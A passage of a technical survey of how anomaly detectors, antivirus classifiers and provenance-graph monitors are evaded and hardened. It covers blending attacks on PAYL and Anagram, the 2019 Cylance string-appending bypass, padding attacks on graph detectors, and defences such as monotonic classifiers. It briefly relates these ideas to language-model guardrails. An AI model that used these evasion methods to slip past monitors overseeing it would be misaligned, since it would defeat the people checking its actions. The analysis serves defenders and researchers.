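The theorem does not guarantee that real monitors are hard to evade, because it concerns the hardest cases and its proof uses artificial monitors built to encode puzzles. PAYL's single-byte profile corresponds to an automaton with one state. Fogla and Lee rewrote the search for the best disguise against it as an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, and gave it to a commercial solver. On a 2 GHz processor of the time, the solver took 6.5 seconds on average and came within 0.2% of the best possible answer. The simpler method from the first paper had produced almost the same result, so it must already have been close to the best. Against the version of PAYL that profiles byte pairs, they used a search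 that starts from a random disguise and keeps making small improvements. It took about ten minutes and usually beat the earlier method.

In cryptography, too, a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in typical cases, so a cipher is useful only if a randomly chosen key is hard to find. Similarly, a monitor would need profiles of real traffic to be hard to match, and PAYL's were not. The attacker also doesn't need the best disguise, only one that scores below the threshold.

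Fogla and Lee suggested that defenders could use the same program to generate disguised attacks and study their scores. Some features raise the scores of benign packets a lot but barely raise those of disguised attacks. If the monitor ignored these features, its operator could lower the threshold without many more false positives. They had not yet tested the idea in detail. It would help only against new disguises that resemble the generated ones.

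### Several models at once

Another defence is to make the attacker match several profiles at once. Perdisci, Gu and Lee, in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-Based Anomaly Detection*, built a monitor from models that each count pairs of bytes a fixed distance apart. In the word "login", the neighbouring pairs are lo, og, gi and in, while the pairs with one letter between them are lg, oi and gn. Together the models capture much of the information in longer sequences without having to count every possible sequence. The monitor used eleven models and flagged a packet if most of them classified it as anomalous, so an attacker has to get past at least six.

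The voting rule affects both the false positive rate and the number of models an attacker must get past. Suppose each of eleven models wrongly flags 0.1% of benign packets, independently of the others. If one vote is enough to flag a packet, an attacker has to get past all eleven, but the false positive rate rises to about 1.1%. Under a majority rule, false positives are much rarer, but an attacker needs to get past only six.

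In practice the models are not independent, because they all describe the same bytes. An attacker who could build the attack entirely out of ordinary text would match every spacing at once. The test was also static, because it included only one blending attack, which the researchers had trained against PAYL and not against the new monitor. They argued that beating all the models together would be difficult, but did not measure it. Fogla and colleagues, who had suggested such combinations, warned that more models require more computation and that too many features can make a monitor fit its training data too closely and raise its error rates.

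### Secret choices about what to measure

PAYL's designers replaced it with a detector called Anagram (Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, *Anagram*). It records which sequences of a fixed length, such as five bytes, occur in normal traffic, but not how often. There are about 1.1 trillion possible five-byte sequences, far too many to estimate their frequencies from a few days of traffic. A packet's score is the share of its sequences that are not in the record. The approach is similar to Forrest and colleagues' system-call detector, but uses bytes instead of calls. When the threshold was low enough to catch every attack in one test, Anagram wrongly flagged 0.006% of packets, compared with 0.089% for a version that used frequencies.

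Fogla's group lent Anagram's designers the program that had produced the blending attacks, and the designers adapted it to fill the spare room in each packet with text that was normal for the target site. Anagram caught all of these attacks, because 15% to 20% of the byte sequences in each packet still belonged to the attack itself. Catching them all required a false positive rate of about 0.1% in the worst case.

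A more careful attacker could reduce the share of unfamiliar byte sequences in a packet, so each installation of Anagram randomly divides the packet's positions into two parts and keeps the division secret. It scores the parts separately and uses the higher score. Suppose a packet has 1,000 sequences, 60 of them unfamiliar, and the threshold is 8%. Scored whole, the packet gets 6% and passes. If the two parts are equal in size and all 60 are in one of them, that part scores 12% and Anagram flags the packet. An attacker who knew the division could put 30 in each part, and the packet would pass.

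Dividing packets this way took little extra computing and left the average false positive rate about the same, although the rate varied more from one random division to another. The designers also tried training separate PAYL models on secret parts of the traffic, which stopped the mimicry attack but made the monitor much slower.

Neither version works well against an attacker who puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. Wang and colleagues estimated that Anagram would have to flag 10% to 25% of all packets to catch this attack. They proposed sending flagged requests to a shadow server, a closely monitored copy of the real server that runs more slowly. A false positive would then delay the user's request. If the copy takes 20% longer and receives a tenth of the requests, the average request takes 2% longer. But one of the monitoring tools they mention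 made programs take three times as long. If a quarter of the requests went to a copy that slow, the average request would take 50% longer.

The division also has to stay secret. *Randomized anagram revisited* describes how an attacker who can send Anagram inputs of their choice for a short time can recover it, which makes evasion easier than it would have been without any randomisation. The paper discusses a simple countermeasure.

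Later keyed detectors follow cryptographic practice more closely. Their designers publish the method and derive every hidden choice from one secret key. An attacker who can see which inputs pass may still learn something about the key from each one. Changing the key regularly would limit the damage, but if the learned profile depends on the key, the monitor has to relearn it after each change.

### Looking for code instead of counting bytes

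Blending attacks changed the statistics of the content, but the content still had to run as a program when it arrived. Fogla and colleagues pointed to detectors that look for executable code, for instance by measuring how long a stretch of a packet the processor could run as instructions. They thought such detectors might catch a blending attack unless the attacker combined it with other tricks. This analysis takes more work per packet than computing byte statistics, a serious drawback on a fast network. It can also miss attacks that contain no machine code, such as one in the Anagram tests that used a web address with a few text commands in it to misuse a feature of an internet forum.

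### IDSMorph and the behaviour around the content

Encryption has since made much of this analysis impossible for a network monitor without the decryption keys. Wang and Stolfo had already noticed that byte values in encrypted traffic are spread almost evenly. This is true of both harmful and benign traffic, so PAYL's score would do little to distinguish them.

The monitor in *IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ignores the payload and uses the size, timing and direction of packets instead. It also records which computers use which services. The idea came partly from a small measurement of ten Google searches, in which the correlation between searches was about 0.6 for content and about 0.99 for packet sizes.

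IDSMorph models normal use of each service separately. A neural network turns each connection into a list of numbers, and the monitor groups similar connections and treats the centre of the largest group as normal. It does this from four points of view: how people use this service, how they use similar services elsewhere, how each computer behaves towards this service, and how that computer behaves across all services. It flags a connection that is too far from normal in any of the four. The centres move as traffic changes, so operators don't have to retrain the neural network.

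When Fu and colleagues replaced the separate profiles of each service's normal traffic with a single profile for the whole network, performance fell by almost 30 points out of 100. A single profile has to cover normal use of every service, so it can miss traffic that is strange for one service but normal for another.

Fu and colleagues tested three ways of hiding attacks: sending them through layers of encryption, making their packets resemble background noise, and copying the packet lengths and byte frequencies of normal traffic. The IDSMorph detector lost less than 2 points on the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The other detectors lost more than 66. In a further test, the attack imitated both the traffic and the observed habits of legitimate users, and IDSMorph lost less than 3 points. Fu and colleagues warn that this result applies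 to the imitation they implemented and does not show that IDSMorph can withstand all attacks of that type. Their simulated users still differed from real ones in how they moved through several steps, and a better imitation might remove that difference.

The monitor also ran for a month at a research organisation, where a red team chose its own attacks and timing. Its F1 score was 99.99, although malicious traffic made up less than 0.0005% of the total. If the labels are right, the monitor handled the base-rate problem remarkably well. Fu and colleagues knew when and where the red team attacked, but acknowledge that this does not prove the remaining traffic was benign. The attacks were also familiar kinds, such as password guessing, scanning and floods of traffic, so the trial is better evidence about surprise attacks than about mimicry.

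IDSMorph needs most behaviour in the groups it learns from to be benign, and it makes no comparison for a new or rarely used service until it has seen enough traffic. Its designers list coordinated imitation across services as an unsolved problem. For example, an attacker who controls an employee's laptop could copy that employee's habits and send stolen files in small amounts through a service the employee uses every day. The theft would be slow, but the monitor could measure little that distinguishes it from normal work.

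## An antivirus model that trusted files resembling a video game, 2019

Unlike an anomaly detector, an antivirus classifier usually learns from both malicious and benign files, so some features of a file raise its suspicion score and others lower it. An attacker who finds out which features lower the score can add them to malware. In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, did this to CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. They appended text from a popular video game to malicious files, and the product then rated most of them safe.

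The malware still worked, because a program can carry data that it never uses. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a warning from a US centre that reports on software flaws, pointed out that adding the text took little skill. Anyone with a copy of a malicious program could do it without rewriting the program.

### Why the model favoured a game

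According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the product reduced each file to 7,000 numbers, which its neural network combined into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most benign). Many of the numbers depended on the file's strings, the pieces of readable text inside it, such as menu labels and error messages.

A second mechanism could overrule the network. *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval* (Luan, Wolff and Wallace, 2019), a patent owned by Cylance, describes a method of this kind. The software treats each file as a point in a space where similar files lie close together. Among the files that the model classifies as malicious, it looks for clusters that contain no known malware and draws a circle around each. It then treats any new file inside one of these circles as harmless. If a circle is too large, the software replaces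 it with several smaller ones.

Skylight's researchers found a few dozen such exceptions in the product, including one named after an online game. They suspected that Cylance had added the exceptions because the network kept misclassifying these programs. They considered disguising malware so that it would fall inside one of the circles, but decided this was unlikely to work because the distance depended on thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change.

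The researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained the main network to recognise the excepted programs as safe, and that the network now relied on the programs' strings. Adding the game's strings did have a huge effect, raising the score of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, from −852 to 999. They had found the game through the exception list, but the weakness they exploited was in the network itself.

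The guess about retraining remains unproven. But Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, conceded that in learning what good files look like, the company might have "overestimated the goodness" of their features. The researchers also ran the altered malware on test machines protected by the product, which did not stop it.

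### How often the trick worked

Skylight reported that the trick worked on all ten top malware programs for May 2019. The researchers then tried 384 malicious files from online collections. When they added the text several times to each file, 88.54% evaded detection, which they rounded to "close to 90%". Vice reported about 84% for the same collection, probably because the text was added only once. The CERT Coordination Center reported about 85%, and said the trick succeeded 50% of the time in Cylance's internal tests.

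Cylance's much lower figure is hard to explain without knowing which files the company tested and how it altered them. The difference matters little to an attacker, because anyone who bought the product could test altered files in private and send only those that passed. The CERT Coordination Center also thought an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

Skylight called its method a universal bypass. BlackBerry Cylance (2019), the company's name after BlackBerry bought it, replied that the method bypassed only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. "Universal" was too strong, since 44 of the 384 files still did not pass. But the same text worked on most of the others, whereas attackers usually have to adapt each malicious program separately.

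### The fix and its limits

The company announced a fix on 21 July, three days after Skylight published. It had three parts:

- The component that reads files would detect attempts to manipulate features and keep them from affecting the score.
- The model would detect when certain features carried too much weight in proportion to the rest.
- Cylance removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

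The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop Skylight's strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but not to remove the underlying weakness. Machine learning models commonly rely too heavily on a few details, and the centre thought attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features. Its main reason was that researchers had already fooled similarly structured neural networks in face recognition and self-driving cars. It advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

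This was an argument by analogy. The centre said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made deception harder, but some existed. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a 2014 attack in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov added content to malicious PDF documents and cut a detector's typical score from nearly 100% to about 33%. It traces the general idea to a 2005 paper by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, who got spam past filters by adding words common in legitimate email.

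Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, also doubted that a quick repair would be enough. He told Vice that the bias towards games existed because the product had been flagging games by mistake. If Cylance removed the bias, the false positives might return. In September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that the trick still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not check this.

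### Allowlists by identity and by resemblance

An exact allowlist checks a file's identity. It can look up the file's hash, a short number computed from the file's entire content, in a list of trusted hashes. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and if the hash function is sound, an attacker has no practical way to make a different file with a trusted hash. An allowlist can also verify a digital signature, which shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

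If Cylance's product had trusted only files with the game's exact hash, appending text from the game to malware would not have helped it evade detection. But the company would have had to add a new hash every time the developers updated the game. Trusting the developers' digital signature avoids this, since they can sign each new version with the same credentials.

A model that has learned the features of trusted software can handle updates, because a new version resembles the old one. For the same reason, it is more likely to classify any other file with those features as safe, including malware with copied text. This creates the kind of overlap described in the first section, and it can be large. An allowlist of hashes leaves practically no overlap to exploit, because two different files almost never share a hash.

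Resemblance is harder to copy when it depends on many features. Although Cylance's circles allowed for some variation between files, Skylight's researchers gave up on imitating them without trying, which is only weak evidence that the circles were secure. The neural network was easier to exploit because a small group of features, which anyone could add, outweighed all the others. Some guardrails for language models apply an allowlist to the format of a message, which raises the same question of what the list checks.

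### Scores that added content cannot lower

A monotonic classifier is a direct answer to this attack, because nothing an attacker adds can lower the score. Suppose x and x′ describe two files as lists of feature values, and x ≤ x′ means that every value in x is no greater than the corresponding value in x′. A classifier f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If adding content to a file can only raise its feature values or leave them unchanged, the score cannot fall.

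The simplest case is a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature the file has. Suppose a malicious file scores 5 and the monitor flags anything above 3. If the attacker adds four benign features with a weight of −1 each, the score drops to 1 and the file passes. If the classifier has no negative weights, adding features can't lower the score, so the file is still flagged.

The same rule can make the classifier less accurate on harmless programs. Suppose a backup program reads and rewrites so many files that its suspicious features add up to 4, while three benign features lower its score to 1.

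| File | Suspicious features | Benign features | Score with negative weights | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Malware with additions | 5 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| Backup program | 4 | −3 | 1 | 4 |

Without negative weights, the monitor flags the backup program. The operator can raise the threshold to 4 to let it through, but the monitor will then also miss malware that scores 4. In practice, developers would train the restricted classifier separately, which would change its other weights, but it still could not use benign features to lower the scores of harmless programs.

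### Choosing the features

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built such a classifier for Windows programs. The group included David Wagner, who had worked on the 2002 mimicry attack. They started with 13 groups of features from an earlier detector and dropped those that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept eight groups, one of them only in part.

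Many features are easy to change in one direction only. A malware author can make a program open extra files or load extra libraries of ready-made functions, but removing a file access or a library is harder because the malware probably needs it.

Other features had to be redefined first. An attacker can switch from one packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) to another, which removes one feature and adds another. Incer and colleagues therefore replaced the separate packer features with a single one that records whether the program uses any packer. They also reversed each signature feature, so that it is 1 when a given trusted company has not signed the program. An attacker can easily remove a signature, but doing so can only raise the program's score.

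The result is a guarantee against every combination of changes that the researchers considered easy, even if the attacker knows the whole model. They relied on their own judgement of which changes were easy and ran no attacks to test it. They accepted that a malware author could probably replace a suspicious library with another way to do the same job, and hoped only that this would take more effort.

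The guarantee also fails if added content can lower a feature's value. Suppose a monitor treats a high proportion of zero bytes as suspicious. If 30 of a file's 100 bytes are zeros, adding 100 nonzero bytes cuts the proportion from 30% to 15%. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) tested models that used a common set of features, including such proportions. They ran eight automated attacks against 200 malicious files that each model had detected. At least one attack succeeded on 28.5% of the files for a monotonic neural network, compared with 18% for an ordinary one.

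They then chose by hand 40 features that were hard for an attacker to reduce, such as the number of functions a program imports. No attack succeeded against the monotonic models using these features, but the models were much worse at distinguishing malware from benign files. The chance that a random malicious file scored above a random benign one was 69% for the monotonic network, compared with about 90% for an ordinary network with the same features. Gimenez and colleagues preferred an ordinary model of another type, which reached about 95% on this measure and resisted the attacks on 98.5% of files. That model may be the better choice for everyday use, although the 98.5% covers only those eight attacks, with a minute allowed for each.

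They also prove that any detector robust against a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic one, given the right description of the files. The proof builds this description from the detector's own scores, so it doesn't help anyone find good features for a new detector.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same approach to monitors that watch a program while it runs. Each new line in the log of the program's activity can only increase the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so harmless filler, which hid the 2002 attack from pH, cannot lower the estimate. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers later applied a similar idea to a language model's answer as it appears.

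### What the guarantee costs

Incer and colleagues compared the monotonic classifier with an ordinary one on more than 1.1 million programs submitted between 2011 and 2014 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. For each of five dates, they trained the classifiers on earlier scans and tested them on the ones that came next. On average, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware with a false positive rate of 1.0%. The ordinary classifier, which used all the original features, detected 74.6% with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

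The researchers call this loss of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It ranged from 8 points on one date to almost 20 on the last. Because they dropped features and made the classifier monotonic at the same time, the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

The Android study by Herzog and colleagues is more recent, includes attacks, and covers 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. Simulated attackers inserted up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps into each malicious one. The strongest attacker knew the model and always chose the piece that lowered the score most. It got more than 95% of detected malware past all but one of the ordinary detectors, and none past the monotonic ones. Herzog and colleagues calculated the effects of each insertion from recorded feature changes, so the test provides better evidence about the models than about the work of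 building the altered apps.

The monotonic detectors lost between 20% and 65% of their F1 score, with a new design called MalSets losing the least. An ordinary neural network adds up the evidence from all of an app's features, so benign features can cancel out malicious ones. MalSets instead keeps only the highest value that any single feature produces for each of its internal measurements. Adding features can't lower that maximum, so only the final step needs non-negative weights, and the weights in earlier steps can be positive or negative.

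MalSets scored 38.4, while the same design without the restriction on its final step scored 48.1. When the attacker altered all malware and both models kept learning from the altered apps, MalSets stayed at 38.4. The unrestricted version fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 if the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps from being picked for human review. The restriction therefore helps when such attacks are common, but if they are rare, an operator who relies on MalSets alone will probably miss more malware than the attackers could have slipped through.

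Some of a monotonic model's errors come from the limited set of features it measures. If a benign app has every measured feature of a malicious one, and others besides, the model must score the benign app at least as high, so it cannot flag the malware without flagging the benign app too. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware when a detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but for only 3% when it could use every feature.

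### Microsoft's mixed system

Incer and colleagues also combined the two kinds of model, flagging a file if either an ordinary or a monotonic classifier flagged it. False positives from the two add up, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would have alone. One pair detected 73% of malware with a false positive rate of about 1%, nearly as good as the ordinary classifier by itself. The monotonic classifier caught 56% of the malware, and an attacker could not hide these files by adding content. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, so those files remained open to evasion.

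Microsoft adopted the idea in late 2018 for the antivirus service it runs on its own servers. Its first monotonic models were linear, much like the example above. They detected less malware overall than the ordinary models, as the company had expected, but caught some malware that benign features would otherwise have hidden. Microsoft later used three monotonic models, and credited one of them with blocking, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, malware that no other model caught. The figure is hard to judge without a false positive rate, but it suggests that adding benign features was a common tactic and that the monotonic models were useful even though they performed worse on their own.

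Microsoft said that these models were key to preventing attacks like the one with the game's strings. Adding such strings cannot lower a monotonic model's own score, but Microsoft feeds the scores of all its models into another model that makes the final decision. The guarantee holds for that decision only if a low score from an ordinary classifier can never cancel a high score from a monotonic one. The simpler rule of flagging a file if either classifier does always preserves the guarantee.

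Microsoft had another advantage because it ran the models on its own servers. Attackers who wanted to test malware against them had to send it to Microsoft, which could watch and respond. Skylight, by contrast, could study Cylance's product privately for as long as it liked. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the whole project took about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

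### Signatures that criminals can buy

Incer and colleagues presumed that malware authors could not get a trusted company's signature. Yet Microsoft reported several kinds of malware with valid code-signing certificates, which developers need to sign software. In many cases, criminals had obtained them by posing as real businesses to the organisations that issue certificates. One example was LockerGoga, ransomware that encrypted the data of industrial companies in early 2019. Microsoft's monotonic models ignored certificates and other signs that a file was benign, so a valid signature could not help malware get past them.

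By 2025 criminals could pay to have their malware signed. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that charged $5,000 to $9,000, with faster service for those who paid more. The group had created over a thousand certificates through Microsoft's own signing service, which checks applicants' identities. It very likely passed those checks with stolen identities from the United States and Canada. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours. Customers used the signatures to pass off malware as familiar programs, including Microsoft Teams, and some then installed ransomware.

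A signature is therefore expensive, but criminals who make millions from ransomware can afford several thousand dollars. In May 2026 Microsoft seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) notes that criminals had traded illicit certificates for more than a decade, and that the group responded to earlier countermeasures by trying to move its customers to another signing service.

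This undermines any monitor that trusts every valid signature, but Incer and colleagues trusted only signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in their data, and then checked each name by hand. A new certificate in the name of an obscure company would not qualify, though one in the name of a company on their list might. Trusting only listed signers is safer, but the monitor then has to judge an honest small developer's first signed program as if it had no signature.

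## Detectors that read the history of a computer's activity, 2023 to 2026

A system-call monitor of the kind Forrest and colleagues built checks only a few consecutive calls by one program at a time. Newer detectors keep a longer history by building a provenance graph, a record of which process (running program) did what to which file, network connection or other process. Each process, file or connection is a node, and each event, such as a process reading a file or starting another process, is an edge between two nodes.

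*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a DARPA exercise in which a professional red team attacked a small network. Firefox connected to a malicious advertising server, which used a backdoor in Firefox to load hostile code into the browser's memory. The code started a new process with full privileges, and that process connected to the attacker's server. Programs start processes and open connections all the time, so these events might not look odd when listed separately. The graph links them into a chain that runs from an unknown web server to a process in control of the machine.

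This seemed to rule out the padding that Wagner and Soto used in 2002. An attacker can still add harmless events, but they have to come from processes the attacker controls, so the graph connects them to the break-in. A detector that kept a record of the whole chain could treat the padding as suspicious too.

Remembering the whole chain causes a different problem, which *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls "dependency explosion". If a detector treats everything that follows from a suspicious event as suspicious, one event can taint millions of processes and files. Designers therefore have to discard some of the history, and attackers can exploit the gaps.

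### How the detectors lose the history

Goyal and colleagues describe the detectors they studied with one formula. A detector flags a graph G if

F(E(N(G))) ≥ α

where N cuts the graph into pieces, E summarises the pieces as a list of numbers, F measures the distance from that list to the nearest benign example, and α is the threshold.

The cutting step limits how far back each piece reaches. The detector Unicorn takes each node with its surroundings up to three steps away, and ProvDetector uses paths of at most ten events. Harmless activity further than this from the break-in ends up in pieces that contain no trace of it and look the same as pieces from an honest user's activity. StreamSpot also replaces names with general types, so the file that stores users' passwords and a holiday photo both become "file".

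The summary has a fixed length, however large the graph is. StreamSpot adds up numbers for all the pieces to get 1,000 totals, and keeps only whether each total is positive or negative. Unicorn records how common each kind of piece is relative to the rest. Both summaries lose how the pieces fitted together, and in both, ordinary activity dilutes unusual activity. If 100 of the 1,000 pieces in an attacker's graph are unusual, adding 4,000 ordinary pieces lowers the unusual share from 10% to 2%. ProvDetector reduces the dilution by summarising only the 20 most unusual paths, but it ignores the rest of the graph.

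These detectors measure the distance to the nearest benign example or group of examples, so the attacker's graph needs to resemble only one of them overall. They then compare that distance with a threshold to make a single decision about the entire graph. StreamSpot, for example, passes any graph within three standard deviations of the centre of a benign group, even if part of the graph resembles nothing in the training data.

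### The attacks of 2023

Goyal and colleagues tested the detectors StreamSpot, Unicorn, ProvDetector, and Pagoda, along with their own neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal graphs. They assumed an attacker who has already broken into the computer and can read its logs to learn what is normal there. The attacker could only add benign activity around the attack, using processes it controlled, without changing the attack itself or tampering with the logs.

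All of the more than 100 attack graphs got past the detectors, but 100 of them record the same attack, in which a user clicks a malicious link and the attacker gains full control. The other is the Firefox attack from the DARPA exercise, which the researchers tried on three of the five detectors. The result is therefore strong evidence of a weakness in these designs, but weaker evidence of how many kinds of attack could exploit it. The researchers had to rebuild ProvDetector and Pagoda from published descriptions and, for Pagoda, some of the original code.

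The table shows roughly how many events the attacker had to add before every attack passed.

| Detector | 100 recordings of the link attack | DARPA attack |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Adding 300,000 events made the attack graphs roughly as large as normal ones, since the benign graphs in that collection averaged about 295,000 events and the attack graphs only 28,000. A simple count of events would not have caught the attacks. A better disguise later got past StreamSpot with 40,000 added events. In the DARPA recording, 80,000 events were less than 2% of the total. ProvDetector took the least effort to fool because it examines a fixed number of paths, and Goyal and colleagues expected the effort to stay the same even for months of activity.

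A disguise made for one detector often failed against another, which suggests running several at once. The researchers ran StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector together on the DARPA attack. The detectors caught the first combination of disguises, but another combination got past all three. As with the byte-statistics monitors, using several models made the attacker do more work but did not prevent evasion.

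In a live test on virtual machines, none of the three detectors raised an alarm even when the attacker did not know which websites the victim usually visited and imitated visits to other popular sites instead. However, ProvDetector ranked some of the added visits among its 20 most unusual paths.

Goyal and colleagues also tried RL-S2V, an existing general-purpose program that learns by trial and error how to alter a graph so that a classifier mislabels it. They ran it against StreamSpot, a relatively simple detector, for seven days in each of several configurations. It never found a successful disguise, so testing with RL-S2V alone would have made StreamSpot look robust. RL-S2V's creators had only used it to change one edge at a time and thought it unlikely to succeed here. When it had to add 100,000 events per attempt, it completed only 604 rounds of training in the week. Goyal and colleagues'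 own program, which uses knowledge of how the detectors summarise a graph, produced an attempt in under two seconds.

### Four replies

Goyal and colleagues suggested that detectors might resist their mimicry attacks by judging individual processes, files or events instead of whole graphs. Benign activity elsewhere in the graph would then have little effect on the malicious process's score. Many later detectors work this way, and several of their designers report that they withstand mimicry.

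CAPTAIN is a rule-based detector that checks each event as it arrives. Wang and colleagues built it partly to control dependency explosion. It gives every process, file and connection a trust score between 0 and 1, and low trust spreads along the edges of the graph. It raises an alarm when a sensitive event involves a score below the threshold for that event. The rules start strict, and CAPTAIN loosens them only where benign training data causes false alarms.

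In one case, an email program regularly read from a server and created a file. CAPTAIN gave the server a middling score of 0.488 and lowered the threshold for creating that file from 0.5 to 0.478, so this routine event no longer caused an alarm. When an attacker used the same program to create a different file, the threshold was still 0.5 and CAPTAIN flagged it. With such adjustments, CAPTAIN raised 343 false alarms on CADETS, one of the recordings from the DARPA exercise, compared with about 13,400 for an older rule-based detector.

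Wang and colleagues then added benign events around attack processes in CADETS and compared CAPTAIN with Flash, a neural-network detector that judges individual nodes. In the example they show, Flash's anomaly score for the attack process dropped sharply after fewer than ten additions, although Flash still detected it. CAPTAIN's score did not change. The designers point out that CAPTAIN judges each event immediately, so the attacker's later actions can't change the verdict. They also argue that normal-looking activity can't offset a rule violation. A monotonic classifier has much the same advantage over an ordinary one.

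The loosened rules are more likely to be the weak point. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker would need the file's exact name to exploit the exception for the email program. That would be an obstacle for an outsider, but the attacker in the 2023 study could read the logs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection on individual computers, cites an analysis in which small changes to commands got past many public detection rules. The survey concludes that neither learned nor rule-based detectors were robust by construction in the settings researchers had evaluated.

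*MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the neural network but changes how it is trained. It makes altered copies of each benign graph by adding or removing nodes and edges and swapping features between nodes. The alterations must be plausible, so a process may connect to the network but a file may not. The neural network learns to give copies of the same graph similar summaries and unrelated graphs different ones. The hope is that an attacker's additions will not change the summary much either.

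MirGuard's F1 score fell from 0.989 without manipulation to 0.872 under the most damaging of five manipulations, which altered both the connections and the features of malicious nodes at a rate of 50%. Under the same manipulation, Flash's score fell from 0.972 to 0.777, and the scores of two other neural-network detectors, MAGIC and Threatrace, fell to 0.655 and 0.489. The comparison probably overstates MirGuard's advantage, because it was trained on similar changes and the others were not.

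*From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIELD, a system that uses a language model to find attacks in logs. A whole log is far too long for the model to read. CADETS alone is about 33 million tokens (word fragments). SHIELD therefore first uses a smaller neural network to find periods that contain suspicious events, then collects the most suspicious events and their surroundings. The language model receives this evidence with a profile of the same programs' normal behavior. It names the malicious entities and writes an account of the attack, which can help it check whether its findings are consistent.

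Without any disguise, SHIELD correctly identified 15 of the 47 malicious entities in CADETS (32%) and made no false detections. The results did not change when Sun and colleagues added 1,000 events as a disguise. With 4,000 events, SHIELD identified 14 malicious entities (30%) and made 3 false detections. The disguise therefore had little effect, but SHIELD missed most of the malicious entities even without it. An analyst might still be satisfied, because a few correct detections can be enough to start an investigation, and other detectors often produce thousands of false detections alongside the correct ones.

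*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each node behaves normally for its identity, defined only by the name of a program or file or the number of a network port. For each identity, it learns the centre of normal behaviour and a radius that covers about 98% of the benign examples. It flags a node that falls outside the radius for its own identity or lies closer to the centre of another. If a process named after a web server starts to behave like a file-search tool, ProvAgent flags it and can show the analyst which tool it resembles. A group of language-model agents then investigates the alerts.

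This should make careless imitation backfire, because activity that is normal for one program can be strange for another. Yan and colleagues ran the 2023 attack program on CADETS and report that detection remained stable. ProvAgent was less successful at separating programs that behave alike. For example, it confused the commands for moving a file and for waiting a few seconds, because the two make nearly the same system calls. Before the agents' investigation, it found 19 malicious entities in CADETS but also raised 1,941 false alarms, so about 1% of its flags were correct.

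### Old disguises as a test of new detectors

None of these four evaluations included a disguise designed against the detector in question.

| Detector | Disguise in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTAIN | The designers' own version of the published method | Score of the example process unchanged |
| MirGuard | Five manipulations based on earlier studies | F1 score down from 0.989 to 0.872 at worst |
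| SHIELD | Goyal and colleagues' program | True detections down from 15 to 14, false ones up from 0 to 3 |
| ProvAgent | Goyal and colleagues' program | Detection reported as stable |

Goyal and colleagues had released their program as a benchmark for future detectors, so it was reasonable to use it. It lets researchers compare detectors under the same attack, and a detector that fails against a program anyone can download has a serious weakness. But the program was adaptive only towards the detectors of 2023, so it is effectively a static test for a later detector with a different design.

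The result was also fairly predictable. The program hides an attack by changing the summary of a whole graph, and its developers had said this might not work on detectors that judge smaller parts. When such a detector passes the test, that confirms their guess but doesn't show how the detector would do against someone who had studied it, as Goyal and colleagues had studied StreamSpot.

The number of added events also matters. SHIELD was tested with at most 4,000. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), which introduces the detector ProvFusion, reproduced the 2023 attack with 1,000 to 5,000 added events and found that they lowered performance modestly but did not hide the attack. In 2023, getting past ProvDetector in a DARPA recording took 10,000 added events, and getting past the other two detectors took 80,000. Sun and colleagues considered even 4,000 excessive, because CADETS contained only 161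 attack entities to which they could attach events, or about 25 additions each. That is a reasonable objection for CADETS, but it may also be a reason to test on a larger attack.

Even the figures for a single recording are hard to compare, because researchers disagree about what counts as malicious. In the CADETS recording, CAPTAIN counts 26 malicious entities, SHIELD 47 and MirGuard 12,846. Some of the larger counts include nodes that are only close to a known part of the attack. Flash had an F1 score of 0.972 on CADETS in MirGuard's comparison, but in SHIELD's it made 43 true detections and 17,272 false ones. Hiding the 26 entities that matter most might barely affect a score based on thousands.

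### A disguise made for the newer detectors

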